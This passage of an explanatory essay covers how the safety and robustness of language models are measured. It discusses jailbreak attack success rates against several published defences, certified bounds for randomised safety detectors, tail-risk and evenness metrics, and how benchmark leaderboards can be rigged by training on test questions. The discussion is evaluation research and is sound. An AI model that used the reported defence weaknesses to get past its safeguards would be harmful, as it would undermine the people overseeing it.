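$$\mathbb{P}(\text{harmful answer to }x)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{p(o\mid x)}{q(o\mid x)}\,\mathbf{1}[o\text{ is harmful}]\right].$$

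Here $q$ is the copy's probability of giving an answer and $p$ is the original model's. If half of the copy's answers are harmful, and the original is 50,000 times less likely to give each one, the estimate is $0.5/50{,}000$, or one in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 100,000 answers to find one harmful answer. If the original model gives a kind of harmful answer that the copy rarely gives, a limited sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low.

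### When someone searches for the worst case

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues tested defences against an attacker with full knowledge of both the model and the defence. They ran one strong attack against three open models and seven defences, using 50 harmful requests, and counted an answer as robust if a phrase matcher classified it as a refusal.

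The four defences that contain no randomness had 0% robustness in 11 of their 12 combinations with the three models, and 2% in the remaining one. The other three defences alter the input at random and scored from 62% to 88%.

Chen, Wei and colleagues consider the scores for the randomised defences very loose upper bounds on robustness, so they did not conclude that these defences work. Randomness can obstruct the search for an attack, which is also why RobustBench had excluded randomised classifiers. They think the other four defences may still be useful, since most real attackers know less than theirs did. The result covers 50 requests, small open models and one threat model, and within those limits it is severe.

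The attack's strength depended heavily on details of its implementation. Against one of the defences, it succeeded on 88.0% of requests in a short run and 99.3% in a longer one. When Chen, Wei and colleagues removed or changed single components, the short run succeeded on as few as 8.0%. An evaluator who made the most damaging of these changes by mistake would have reported 92% robustness instead of 12%.

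To bound the randomised defences from below, they used a mathematical guarantee. It applies to a *safety detector*, a program that scores a request as harmful or harmless before the model answers. The defence scores many randomly altered copies of the request $x$ and takes the average, $g(x)=\mathbb{E}[f(z)]$, where $z$ is an altered copy and $f$ is the detector's score for it. Chen, Wei and colleagues calculated the lowest value $g$ could take if an attacker replaced up to $d$ *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model reads. If that value stays above the detector's threshold $\tau$,

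$$\min_{x'}\,g(x')\ge\tau,$$

no attack of that size can make the detector pass the request. The average guaranteed size was 2.02 tokens for a detector based on GPT-4o. For a detector based on Llama-3-8B it was 6.41 tokens, in a setting where the attacker may change only a padded region of the input.

The attack used 20 tokens, which is more than either guarantee covers on average. The guarantees also apply only to how the detector classifies known harmful requests, not to what the language model says once a request gets through. True robustness against a 20-token attack could be anywhere from zero to the 62 to 88% measured under that attack.

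### Why the worst case became harder to measure

Rando and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, argue that robustness is generally harder to measure in language models than in image classifiers. Image researchers had a narrow, shared problem because they limited how much an attack could change each pixel. Text has no obvious equivalent, because a model should refuse to give dangerous instructions however the prompt is written. Researchers therefore usually let the attacker write anything. Automated attacks on image classifiers worked better than those people devised, but people still found better attacks on language models when Rando and colleagues wrote. A language model's score against an automated attack may therefore be far from its worst case. Companies also update their models without notice, so a second team may test a different system under the same name.

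They conclude that models may have improved against average attacks but that worst-case robustness has "barely improved", because most models still produce harmful text under attack. This shows that the worst case is still bad, but not how much more effort an attack now takes, and a large increase in effort would help defenders. They also argue that nobody can measure worst-case robustness well, which makes a lack of progress as hard to establish as progress. They discuss the opposing view that the field has simply given up a toy problem for the real one, and respond that researchers should keep the two separate, using demonstrations to show real harm and small, exactly defined problems to measure progress.

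Outside checks on defences may also be rarer. Researchers broke more than 50 published defences of earlier models, but *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) predicts that this will not happen on the same scale for language models, because the models are so expensive to run and the attacks so inefficient that many researchers lack the means or the incentive.

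### What the average over categories hides

Most benchmarks still publish a plain average. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 26 models in *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models*, many of them built to reason at length before answering. They report one attack success rate for each model across ten kinds of harm, and list some kinds separately. Two of the models have similar overall rates, 70.1% for GLM-Z1-32B and 68.3% for DPSK-Qwen-14B. The table shows four kinds of harm, with the last two columns calculated from the others.

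| Model | Economic crime | Violence | Copyright | Self-harm | Average of the four | Worst of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-32B | 70.3% | 67.6% | 71.4% | 73.5% | 70.7% | 73.5% |
| DPSK-Qwen-14B | 59.5% | 64.9% | 97.1% | 58.8% | 70.1% | 97.1% |

The second model looks slightly safer on average but almost never refuses requests that violate copyright. A company worried about self-harm should prefer it and one worried about copyright should not, so a single ranking will be wrong for one of them.

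*SHARP* (2026), a benchmark of social harm, scores the tail in a way that falls between the average and the worst case. Each prompt $q$ gets a risk score $L_q$ on a logarithmic scale, and the main measure for comparing models is the conditional value at risk, which Robey and colleagues had used to train image classifiers:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.95}=\mathbb{E}\big[L_q\mid L_q\ge \mathrm{VaR}_{0.95}\big],$$

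where $\mathrm{VaR}_{0.95}$ is the score that marks off the worst 5% of prompts. Take a model with a score of 3 on each of 100 prompts, and another with 50 on six prompts and 0 on the rest. Both average 3, but their tail scores are 3 and 50. One freak answer cannot decide the tail score, and concentrated failures show up in it, but it covers only the prompts on the list.

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, measured instead how far an average can be trusted. They divide a benchmark into $k$ groups of similar questions, where group $i$ holds a share $w_i$ of the questions and the model's accuracy on it is $A_i$. Writing $\mu$ for the overall accuracy and $h$ for a scale set by the typical spread, they compute

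$$K_i=e^{-((A_i-\mu)/h)^2},\qquad p_i=\frac{w_iK_i}{\sum_j w_jK_j},\qquad \text{HARMONY}=-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\log p_i.$$

The score is 1 when all the groups contribute equally to the result, and it falls as a few of them dominate or as some move further from the average. The street camera that scored 80% in all four kinds of weather gets 1, while the one that scored 90% in three and 50% in fog gets 0.79.

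Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated HARMONY for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models. They then removed overly similar questions, removing more where HARMONY was low. Accuracy barely changed on benchmarks with high HARMONY scores, such as BoolQ, but changed substantially on others, including the medical test PubMedQA. The benchmarks test ability, not safety. HARMONY measures how even accuracy is across a benchmark, so a high score doesn't guarantee good accuracy on the worst part. A model with 90% accuracy on one half of a benchmark and 50% on the other still gets a perfect 1, because both halves are equally far from the average.

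### How the rule changes the order

A model can have a higher average score than another model and still score lower on most tasks. Suppose model C scores 90, 60 and 60 on three tasks and model D scores 70, 65 and 65. C has the higher average, 70 against 66.7, but D scores higher on two of the three tasks.

Oh (2026), in *Position*, checked how often leads of this kind are fragile. He took the top models (usually 20) on each of ten public leaderboards for language, vision, speech and other fields, and compared them in pairs. For each pair he asked whether the model with the better average also had these properties:

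1. Its lead is more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the differences between tasks.
2. It wins on more than 60% of the tasks.
3. Its lead would survive the removal of the most favourable fifth of the tasks.

Between 39% and 75% of the pairs failed at least one test, depending on the leaderboard. On MMLU, a language-model exam with 57 subjects, failures were most common among the top ten models, where people care most about the order, and adding subjects didn't reduce them. On one forecasting benchmark, the failure rate rose from 62% to 75% when the error measure changed from absolute to squared error, with the same models and data. A pair that fails a test may still differ in a way that matters, and the thresholds are conventions. But it is often wrong to assume that the first-place model is better all round.

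Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, treated a leaderboard as an election in which the tasks vote for models. Developers can cheat by training on the test questions of some tasks, and Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks a model would need to cheat on to come first. For a ranking by average score, let $G_{(1)}\ge G_{(2)}\ge\dots$ be the points the model could still gain on each of the $m$ tasks, largest first, and $\Delta$ its distance behind the leader. The answer is the smallest $k$ with

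$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}G_{(i)}\ge m\,\Delta.$$

A model that trails by two points in average score on a 20-task benchmark needs 40 more points in total, and could gain them all on a single task where it scores 50. *Mean win rate* is the average, across tasks, of the share of models that a model equals or beats, so a large gain on one task cannot make up for middling places on the others. The table gives the number of tasks the median model would need.

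| Ranking rule | MMLU (22 models, 57 tasks) | BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models, 24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of tasks, pair by pair | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The calculation favors cheating by assuming that it earns a perfect score on the targeted task and lowers no other score. Another flaw of mean win rate is that adding or removing a third model can change the order of two others. HELM, the project behind the MMLU figures, first used mean win rate but chose average scores for a new leaderboard in 2025, partly for that reason.

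Gordienko and colleagues did not examine ranking models by their worst task, the rule closest to the aims of robustness research, but the same reasoning applies. To reach the top, a developer would need to train only on the tasks where the model scores below the best rival's lowest score, which for a strong model with one weak spot is a single task. This directs effort to the right place if the training repairs the weakness in general. But if the model learns only the test questions, it reaches the top with the weakness still there, so a worst-case leaderboard needs hidden or changing questions even more than one that ranks by average score.
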